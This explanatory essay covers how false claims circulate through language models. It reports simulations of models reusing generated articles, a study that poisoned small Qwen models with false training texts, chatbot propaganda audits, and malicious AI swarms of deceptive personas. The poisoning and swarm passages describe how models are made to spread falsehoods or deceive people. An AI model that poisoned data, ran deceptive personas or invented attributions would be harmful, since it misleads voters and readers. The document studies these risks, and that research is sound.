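A false claim can keep circulating after it is corrected because language models write from other texts, some of which still contain it. When models reused generated articles in a simulation, the false claims appeared in full slightly more often, but nearly all of the increase came from one model. In 2026 audits, popular chatbots rejected most of the state propaganda they were asked about, though some models still gave wrong answers after a fact-check appeared. None of these studies measured what readers believed or felt.

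### How an article passes on a claim without endorsing it

Suppose a news site asks a language model to write an article about the city council race. The model receives several posts repeating the bribery story and one report of the retraction, and it writes: "Many residents say the candidate took $20,000 from a builder in March, while others dispute this."

The sentence gives the amount, source and date of the alleged bribe, which is all another writer needs to repeat the accusation, even though it does not state that the candidate took the money. It also makes a retraction look like a disagreement, because it leaves out that the newspaper withdrew its own story. Once the site publishes the article, another model may find it in a web search and use it as a source, even if the original posts have disappeared.

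Parts of this loop have appeared outside the laboratory. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes sites such as the "Boston Times", which looked like local American newspapers but belonged to a Russian influence operation that produced some of their content with AI. In July 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated the operation's stories in about 32 percent of tests run by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and employs Sadeghi. The tests do not show how many of the repeated stories came from AI-written text.

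### A simulated community of writers

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated the loop with four language models, one each from the Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM series. Liu paired each of twelve facts with a false version that changed a single detail. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, but the false version placed it in Houston.

Each model wrote two short articles per round for five rounds. For each article, it received twelve texts and instructions to write for a general audience using them. Six texts gave the false version, two gave the correct one, and two provided shared background. From the third round, the remaining two were either articles from the previous round or outside material, three quarters of which gave the false version. Comparing these two conditions shows what changes when generated articles replace some of the outside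 material.

Liu measured three things separately: whether an article contained the complete false claim (presence), whether it explicitly said the claim was false (rejection) and whether it presented the claim as true (endorsement). Sentences about the bribe would score like this:

| Sentence | Presence | Rejection | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The candidate took a bribe from a builder." | Yes | No | Yes |
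| "The story that the candidate took a bribe from a builder is false." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Many residents say the candidate took a bribe from a builder." | Yes | No | No |
| "An audit found the candidate's finances in order." | No | No | No |

A researcher who counted only endorsements would give the last three sentences the same score, although the third spreads the accusation without correcting it.

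The next table shows the results of the final round, with 96 articles in each condition. The differences are in percentage points.

| Content of the article | Outside material | Reused articles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Complete false claim, not rejected | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| Endorsement of the false claim | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
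| Rejection of the false claim | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |
| Endorsement of the correct version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 | −9.38 to 3.12 |

Only the increase in presence is statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall in endorsement is larger, but it varied so much between facts that it could be due to chance. GLM produced these scores. When Qwen scored the same articles, presence again rose (from 79 to 84) and endorsement again fell (from 19 to 9).

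Kimi accounts for six of the seven additional articles with a complete false claim. Its count rose from 17 to 23 out of 24, Qwen's rose by one, and the others did not change. DeepSeek's could not rise because all 24 of its articles already contained one. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of facts but not the choice of models, so a different set of models might give a quite different average.

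The supply of false material probably mattered much more than the reuse of articles. Even without reuse, 85 of the 96 articles contained the complete false claim. A writer who sees six accounts that place a briefing in Houston and two that place it in Washington has little reason to dismiss Houston, especially if the task is to write from the material rather than check it. Liu did not vary this mix, so the simulation cannot show what happens when accurate accounts are in the majority. The accurate texts also gave the right detail without saying that the Houston story was false. An explicit correction might have worked better.

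### Does it help to remove the false detail?

In a second experiment, Liu took second-round articles that reported the false version without endorsing or rejecting it, and replaced the false detail with a vague phrase of the same length. For example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". GLM and DeepSeek then wrote new articles from either the original or the edited versions, together with the usual outside material.

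The editing made almost no difference. Across the twelve facts, when the models received the originals, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 36 when they received the edited versions. In a second run, the count was 36 in both conditions. One article written after the edit again stated that most community posts placed the event in Houston.

This is unsurprising, since six other texts still mentioned Houston. The edits also reached fewer than half of the earlier articles, because the rest did not qualify or the changes failed a check. The result suggests that editing one article achieves little while other copies of the claim remain available, but the detail may still do harm when that article is a writer's main source. In another case, GLM repeated an error about a quotation in both of its articles when it received the originals and in neither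 when it received the edited versions. The second run gave the same result.

Sadeghi reports a similar problem with real chatbots. By May 2025, some had stopped citing the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, but they still repeated Russian falsehoods and cited other propaganda sites instead.

### False claims in training data

A model can also learn a false claim in training, when developers adjust its internal settings to make it better at predicting text. The model may then repeat the claim even when it isn't given a source, so correcting a web page that contains the claim may not change the model's answer.

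Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained four small versions of Qwen2.5, an older model. The training texts covered 52 items, and the false ones gave a plausible wrong answer, such as that hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck. The texts imitated news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, academic writing and social media, so each claim appeared in many wordings.

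| False texts as a share of the additional training | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

(The paper's abstract gives the figure of more than 55 percent for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, but the detailed results show it only for the two highest levels.)

The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent, so false answers mainly replaced correct ones. For a while, the models could also justify their errors fluently, for example by claiming that helium has four protons. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of their errors were unclear answers rather than the specific falsehood in the English texts.

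These conditions were extreme because the additional training contained only these items, whereas a false claim on the web is mixed in with an enormous amount of other text. The largest model had 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and larger models may respond differently. The researchers also did not follow the false texts with accurate ones, so the experiment shows how an error can replace knowledge but not whether the error would persist after a correction.

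Some evidence also comes from ordinary training data. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* on how state control of the media can shape models' answers. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the models in that study described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. However, a favourable description is not necessarily false.

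Training data can also contain corrections. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models rejected 93 percent of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76 percent of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other reliable sources are also more likely to cover, so the fact-checks may explain only part of the gap. Overall, 3 percent of the responses repeated the disinformation, and another 16 percent would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true.

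### How often do chatbots repeat propaganda?

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots pointed out the false assumption.

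On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the stories. They endorsed propaganda less than a quarter of the time, because some of the other answers were muddled but partly right. The first page of ordinary search results left the false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did so most often. Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use.

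One answer closely resembled the invented sentence about the bribe. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, tested the effect of corrections more directly by asking several models about each claim just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. Over five months, it listed 33 major errors before publication and 6 after. All the models that had accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair plane window later answered correctly. For five other claims, at least one model still answered wrongly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor,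 Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

Several of the improved answers cited Full Fact's articles, which suggests that the fact-checks helped. But the staff did not repeat questions about claims that had no new fact-check, and a model can give different answers to the same question. Google also objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims.

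Earlier audits show no clear trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had put the rate at 20 percent only a month earlier, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at more than 28 percent in January 2026. The January audit used just ten false claims, so a few difficult ones could change the result considerably.

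The choice of questions matters even more. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots the following month for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), and only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported the disinformation. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they identified it as disinformation.

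The two teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard suspects that propagandists flood the web to influence AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked narrow questions that reliable sources had published little about. They call such gaps "data voids". Both explanations may be right, since a propagandist can invent a story so specific that nobody else has written about it.

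Some studies count citations instead of false statements. Euronews (2025) reports that chatbots cited Russian propaganda sites in one in five answers about Ukraine. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from an American think tank, found that most answers about international conflicts cited propaganda. These figures do not show how often the answers were false, because a chatbot may cite a site to refute it.

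### How far does the comparison with belief echoes go?

A false claim can keep influencing both people and language models when the correct information is available. A model that searches the web may find an accusation but miss the retraction. This loosely resembles the retrieval-failure account, in which a person recalls the accusation but not the correction.

The comparison fails because a belief echo is by definition an attitude, and a model's output is not. When a model writes that many residents accuse the candidate, this is not evidence that it dislikes the candidate or has accepted that there was no bribe. Churina and colleagues use "belief" to mean that a model assigns a higher probability to one answer than to another, and they mention the illusory truth effect only as an analogy.

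Repetition also seems to affect people and models differently. People's belief in a claim rises most at the first exposure and by less with each repetition, while the models in *Layer of Truth* often kept giving the correct answer for a long time and then switched abruptly. Part of this difference may come from the measurement, because a gradual change in probabilities looks sudden if researchers record only which answer is most probable.

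The remedies differ too. If a model repeats the bribery story only because it appears in the texts supplied to it, deleting every copy removes that cause of the error, whereas nobody can delete the story from a voter's memory.

Liu's simulation also cannot measure a remaining effect like those in the human experiments, because every community received the false version. A comparison group that never saw it would be easy to add by having the same models write from accurate texts alone.

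Model-written articles could still contribute to belief echoes in people. When a voter reads that many residents accuse the candidate, the repetition may make the accusation seem truer. Wording that expresses doubt can weaken that effect, but "many residents say" may sound more like support than doubt. To test this, researchers would have to show people articles that endorse, reject, merely report or omit the accusation, then ask separately whether they believe it and how much they like the candidate.

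## Does automated text generation weaken the public's defences against falsehood?

There is little evidence so far that automated text generation has weakened the public's defences overall. It makes false text much cheaper to produce, but that does more harm only if more people read false text as a result, and the evidence that they do is weak. The danger is greatest when a campaign reaches people who would not otherwise have seen the claim, and few of them ever see a correction.

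The argument that it does weaken those defences goes like this:

1. Language models make false text cheaper to produce.
2. People therefore see more of it.
3. Seeing a claim repeatedly makes it more believable.
4. Corrections remove only part of a claim's influence.
5. The harm therefore grows faster than corrections can repair it.

The conclusion could be wrong even if everything above it is right, because language models also help people who write corrections.

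### Is false text really cheaper?

DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda site, more than doubled its output after its operators began using an OpenAI model. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from China's state news agency, Xinhua, quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower. She says that people can now run influence operations very cheaply, at a quality that was impossible in 2016. Loth, Kappes and Pahl write in *Industrialized Deception* (2026), a review of recent research, that computing power has replaced human labour as the limit on disinformation campaigns.

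False text has always been easy to write, however. Anyone can invent the bribery story in a minute, and Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) point out in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a great many false posts already go unnoticed. On this view, automation saves too little effort to matter.

A convincing campaign needs more than one false sentence, and the supporting material used to take a lot of work to produce. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write their articles, and legitimate outlets published some of them before OpenAI stopped the effort.

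### Does more text mean more readers?

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the new web is written with AI. They sampled websites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and ran the longest English paragraph from each page through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35 percent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, compared with almost none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

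This figure estimates how much AI text is published, not how much people see, because it counts a website that nobody visits the same as one with a million readers. It also includes human writing that a model helped with, and most of the text may be accurate. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from the sampled sites and found no sign that errors were more common in months with more AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). But with only 33 months of data, the true relationship could be anything from moderately negative to slightly positive.

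Counts of false claims have the same limitation. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the US midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October. One appearance might have ten views and another ten million, and AI did not necessarily produce all 432.

Simon and colleagues argue that demand limits how much false information people consume. People who want it can already find more than they have time to read, while most others get their news from a few familiar outlets. Because attention is limited, a new false article has to displace something else people would have read. A propagandist who can produce text for free still needs money or effort to reach readers.

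Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, review measurements that support this view. The team includes Emily Thorson.

| What researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Americans' visits to news sites that went to untrustworthy sites, around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| Web traffic to untrustworthy sites in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% |
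| Fake news sites' share of Americans' media diet, including television | 0.1% |
| Content from Russia's Internet Research Agency in Americans' Facebook feeds before the 2016 election | 0.004% |

The Russian posts in the last row reached as many as 126 million Americans, but they made up a small share of the content in those people's feeds.

Exposure is also very uneven. On Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. For 1,000 users and 1,000 exposures, this would mean:

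| Users | Exposures | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 most exposed | 700 | 70 |
| Next 90 | 280 | About 3 |
| Other 900 | 20 | 0.02 |

If a language model doubled the number of posts and they spread in the same way, nine in ten users would still see almost none of them. The ten heaviest users would see 140 posts each instead of 70. If those posts all made the same claim, the extra ones would probably add little to these users' belief in it, because the effect of repetition levels off.

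These figures weaken the argument but don't refute it. Most are from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers usually counted visits to websites with a poor reputation, a method that misses false stories elsewhere and includes accurate articles on those sites. They also had little data from phone apps, or from countries outside the United States and Western Europe, where Budak and colleagues think the harm may be greater.

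National averages can hide local harm, too. A false story about a city council candidate could be a negligible part of what Americans read and still reach most of the people who vote in that race. Belief echoes are also most likely for candidates like this, whom voters know little about. Budak and colleagues want platforms to concentrate on the small group with heavy exposure, because they think violence and other real-world harm are most likely to start there.

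Other researchers are more worried. Scientific American describes a vigorous academic debate and cites a *Nature* commentary that calls online misinformation an even bigger threat to democracy than people think.

### Could AI-run personas find new readers?

Loth and colleagues and other researchers who issued warnings in 2026 are concerned less with the amount of text than with who seems to be writing it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that:

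- keep persistent identities and memories;
- pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content;
- adapt to people's responses as they happen;
- need little human oversight;
- can work across several platforms.

Suppose someone spreads the bribery story this way. One persona spends months discussing parking in a neighbourhood group, and another gives advice in a group for parents. In the week before the vote, both mention hearing about a bribe. The story reaches people who were not looking for false news, and the campaign does not have to buy an audience.

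The argument about demand does not account well for this possibility. Simon and colleagues mention chatbots that form relationships with people and then feed them false information, but in 2023 they set the idea aside as entirely speculative. The Iranian operation got around the same obstacle more simply, because its invented reporters reached the existing readers of real news outlets.

It is unclear whether AI swarms would change many minds. Schroeder and colleagues accept that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They suggest that AI could overcome the cost and slow pace of human-run campaigns. But if the 2016 campaign failed because political persuasion is difficult, a faster version could fail too.

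Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend largely on whether platforms reward coordinated posts from unknown sources, and that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets. Loth and colleagues also describe a shift to autonomous agents that plan and refine campaigns, but their main example of a working system is one that researchers designed to investigate foreign manipulation. The case for alarm therefore rests mostly on what swarms could do, and there are few measurements of their effect on public opinion.

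### What happened in the 2026 midterms?

Campaigns used AI on a large scale in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, though mainly for advertisements rather than synthetic text. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90 percent of the ads.

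These figures support Simon and colleagues' point about the cost of reaching people. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads backed by more than $137 million, according to Xinhua. That is an average of over $600,000 per ad, and AI can do little to reduce the price of airtime.

AI-generated ads are not necessarily false, but some were misleading. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative nonprofit group used AI ads that distorted the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. He became one of the year's most deepfaked candidates and won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) concludes that such ads did not sway voters in general.

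Talarico's victory is weak evidence for that conclusion. Republicans lost races up and down the ballot, so he might have won by more without the ads. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them. A little-noticed council race would also be a better place to look for belief echoes than a famous Senate race, where voters hear much else about the candidates. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI, so later ads may work better.

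*After the Vote*, a review by Open Measures, a company that monitors online platforms, found that the results of the vote heightened tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity. This counts against the most dramatic predictions, but it does not show whether voters believed more falsehoods than before or thought less of the people those falsehoods were about.

### Do repetition and incomplete correction make matters worse?

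Repetition makes claims more believable, but only a little for news headlines, and the experiment with the two Twitter campaigns detected no increase in belief. Budak and colleagues add that the effects of media messages tend to fade quickly and that competing messages weaken them. Outside a laboratory, even a brief effect may require sustained repetition.

Automation could provide that repetition, since an AI persona can post around the clock for months at little cost. The main danger would then be long campaigns aimed at people who hear little about the subject from anyone else.

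Corrections usually leave some of a claim's influence in place, but the amount varies. The remaining effect was close to zero for well-known politicians in 2020, and chatbots lowered some people's belief in conspiracy theories below its starting level. Whether false claims do more harm than corrections can undo therefore depends on how many people see each message, as well as on how well the corrections work.

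### How much does the reach of a correction matter?

Suppose the bribery story raises its readers' belief in the bribe by 10 points on a 100-point scale. A correction then reaches 30 percent of those readers and repairs 80 percent of the damage in each of them. These numbers are only an illustration, since real claims and corrections vary widely. The average shift that remains among everyone who read the story is:

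remaining shift = initial shift × (1 − reach × repair)

Here that is 10 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or 7.6 points. The table compares two ways of improving the correction.

| Correction | Reach | Repair | Average remaining shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 80% | 7.6 |
| Perfect repair | 30% | 100% | 7.0 |
| Double the reach | 60% | 80% | 5.2 |

Perfecting the correction reduces the false claim's average effect by 0.6 points, while showing the unimproved correction to twice as many people reduces it by 2.4. Wider reach helps more because readers who never see the correction account for 7.0 of the 7.6 points. The claim still has an effect of 2 points on each reader who does see the correction, which adds only 0.6 to the average.

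The same arithmetic applies to how much people like the candidate. If the remaining 2 points are a belief echo, eliminating it would help much less than reaching more of the story's readers with the correction.

Small improvements follow the same pattern. One more percentage point of reach lowers the average shift by 0.08 points, and one more percentage point of repair lowers it by 0.03. A fact-checker with these numbers could justify spending up to about 2.7 times as much on an extra point of reach as on an extra point of repair.

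### When would a better correction matter more?

Doubling a correction's reach helps more than perfecting its repair only if the correction already repairs more than half of the damage among the people it reaches. If reach is 30 percent and "repair" is the share of damage repaired, doubling the reach gains 10 × 0.3 × repair, while perfecting the repair gains 10 × 0.3 × (1 − repair). The two gains are equal when repair is 50 percent.

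Many laboratory estimates are not far above that threshold. Corrections removed 53 to 60 percent of the effect in two of the meta-analyses, and about 60 percent of the damage to the 27 fictional candidates at the later ratings. Debriefing removed only 41 percent of the added hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines. At 41 percent, the original correction would leave 8.8 points, doubling its reach would leave 7.5, and removing the whole effect among the people it originally reached would leave 7.0.

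The result could also reverse over time. If people forget, within a month, half of what they learned from a correction, a repair of 80 percent falls to 40 percent. This assumes that the false story's influence does not fade too, but it often does.

Improving the repair also matters more when most readers already see the correction. If a platform notifies the users who saw the bribery story and 90 percent of them read the notice, the remaining shift is 2.8 points. Getting everyone to read the notice would reduce it to 2.0, while fully repairing the shift among those who do read it would reduce it to 1.0.

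The calculation also assumes that new readers respond like the earlier ones. People who have avoided a correction may be those who least want to believe it. In the original example, reaching new readers would do better than perfect repair only if the correction repaired more than 20 percent of the damage in those readers.

Finally, publicizing a correction more widely can tell people about an accusation they had never heard. Suppose the bribery story reached 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 and lowered their ratings of the candidate by 10 points. The newspaper then doubles the correction's reach from 30 to 60 percent of the town. This repairs another 2.4 points per reader of the story on average, or 2,400 points in total. But 2,700 people who had not read the story now learn of the accusation. If each of them came to like the candidate just 0.9 points less, the gain would disappear. Sending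 the correction only to people who saw the story avoids this problem.

### Can corrections keep up?

Automation may also increase the number of people who see a false story. In the original example, 1,000 readers kept an average shift of 7.6 points, for a total of 7,600. The next table shows how far the correction would have to reach to keep the total at that level, if it still repairs 80 percent of the damage.

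| Readers of the false story | Reach needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 1,500 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 93% |
| 3,800 | 100% |
| More than 3,800 | Not possible |

The best version of the claim that harm can outgrow correction rests on incomplete repair, which is a minor problem in the first row but decisive in the last. Even if everyone saw the correction, each reader would keep 2 points, so a large enough audience would always produce more harm than before.

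However, it depends on a large increase in readers, and the 35 percent estimate for new websites isn't evidence of one. A modest increase in readers would be manageable if corrections also spread further. The calculation also covers only one story. If AI multiplied the number of different stories instead, fact-checkers might not get to most of them, and no correction would reach the people who read those.

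### What if people stop believing anything?

The five-step argument covers only the harm that comes from people believing something false. But public defences also depend on people believing what is true. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry AI-generated campaign ads will lead voters to doubt real material.

Loth and colleagues discuss Emilio Ferrara's theory of a "Generative AI Paradox". The theory is that if people cannot tell synthetic material from real material, and checking it takes far more work than making it, it may be sensible to discount all digital evidence. Fact-checks are digital evidence too, so this doubt would make corrections less effective.

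People already seem to overestimate the problem. Budak and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans guessed that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, far above any measured share. Most Americans in Dolezal and colleagues' survey thought they were encountering more false information as AI text spread, but the check of websites found no such trend. Exaggerated alarm may itself do harm, because general warnings about fakes can make people trust real recordings less. Simon and colleagues raise the same concern about news.

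Doubt can also be useful if people direct it at the right things. Schroeder and colleagues expect that some people will become more sceptical of unverified posts and turn to professional journalism. A voter who ignores an anonymous post about the bribe is better defended than before if she still trusts the newspaper's retraction, but not if she dismisses that too. Neither survey measured which of these is happening.

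### Who will use AI to mislead, and who to correct?

AI makes both false stories and corrections easier to write, but only the corrections need checking. A single fact-check can answer a thousand rewordings of the bribery story, provided readers see that they all make the same claim. Each new accusation needs its own investigation, so invented stories burden fact-checkers more than paraphrases do.

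Schroeder and colleagues explain that well-meaning swarms could not simply cancel out malicious ones, because platforms tend to reward posts that provoke outrage or fear, and honest groups cannot use deception or impersonation. A newspaper retracting the bribery story, for example, could not invent fifty neighbours to vouch for the candidate.

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic, because people see far more reliable news than misleading content. They cite an estimate that for misleading content to outweigh reliable content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. This is a good reason not to expect a general collapse of the public's defences, but it is less reassuring for a council candidate whom no reliable outlet covers.

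Propagandists and political campaigns have adopted AI quickly. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials have found it harder. AI companies communicate little with them, and officials who do have access to the tools often lack the time or skills to use them well. Officials also regard public trust as their most valuable asset and worry about inaccurate AI content. A propagandist loses little by making a mistake, but officials could lose that trust by giving one wrong polling date, so they have good reason to be slow.

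The AI products that people already use may turn out to be the most important source of corrections. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, although most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video. Bode and Groome describe another audit in which about 92 to 95 percent of answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were accurate. The answers were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

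Few people ask chatbots, however. In a Pew Research Center survey that Bode and Groome cite, only 8 percent of American adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. AI search summaries seem to reach many more. Xinhua describes a survey by a foundation for political consultants in which about two in five voters had received election details from one. If such a summary corrected the bribery story for another 30 percent of its readers, that would do more good than perfecting the newspaper's retraction. But in NPR and NewsGuard's tests, these summaries left propaganda unchallenged more often than chatbots did.

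Campaigns have noticed how many voters these answers reach. Xinhua reports that Run for Something, a left-wing advocacy group, has launched a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite most often. Campaigns could use this knowledge to get models to correct false accusations against their own candidate or repeat false accusations against an opponent.
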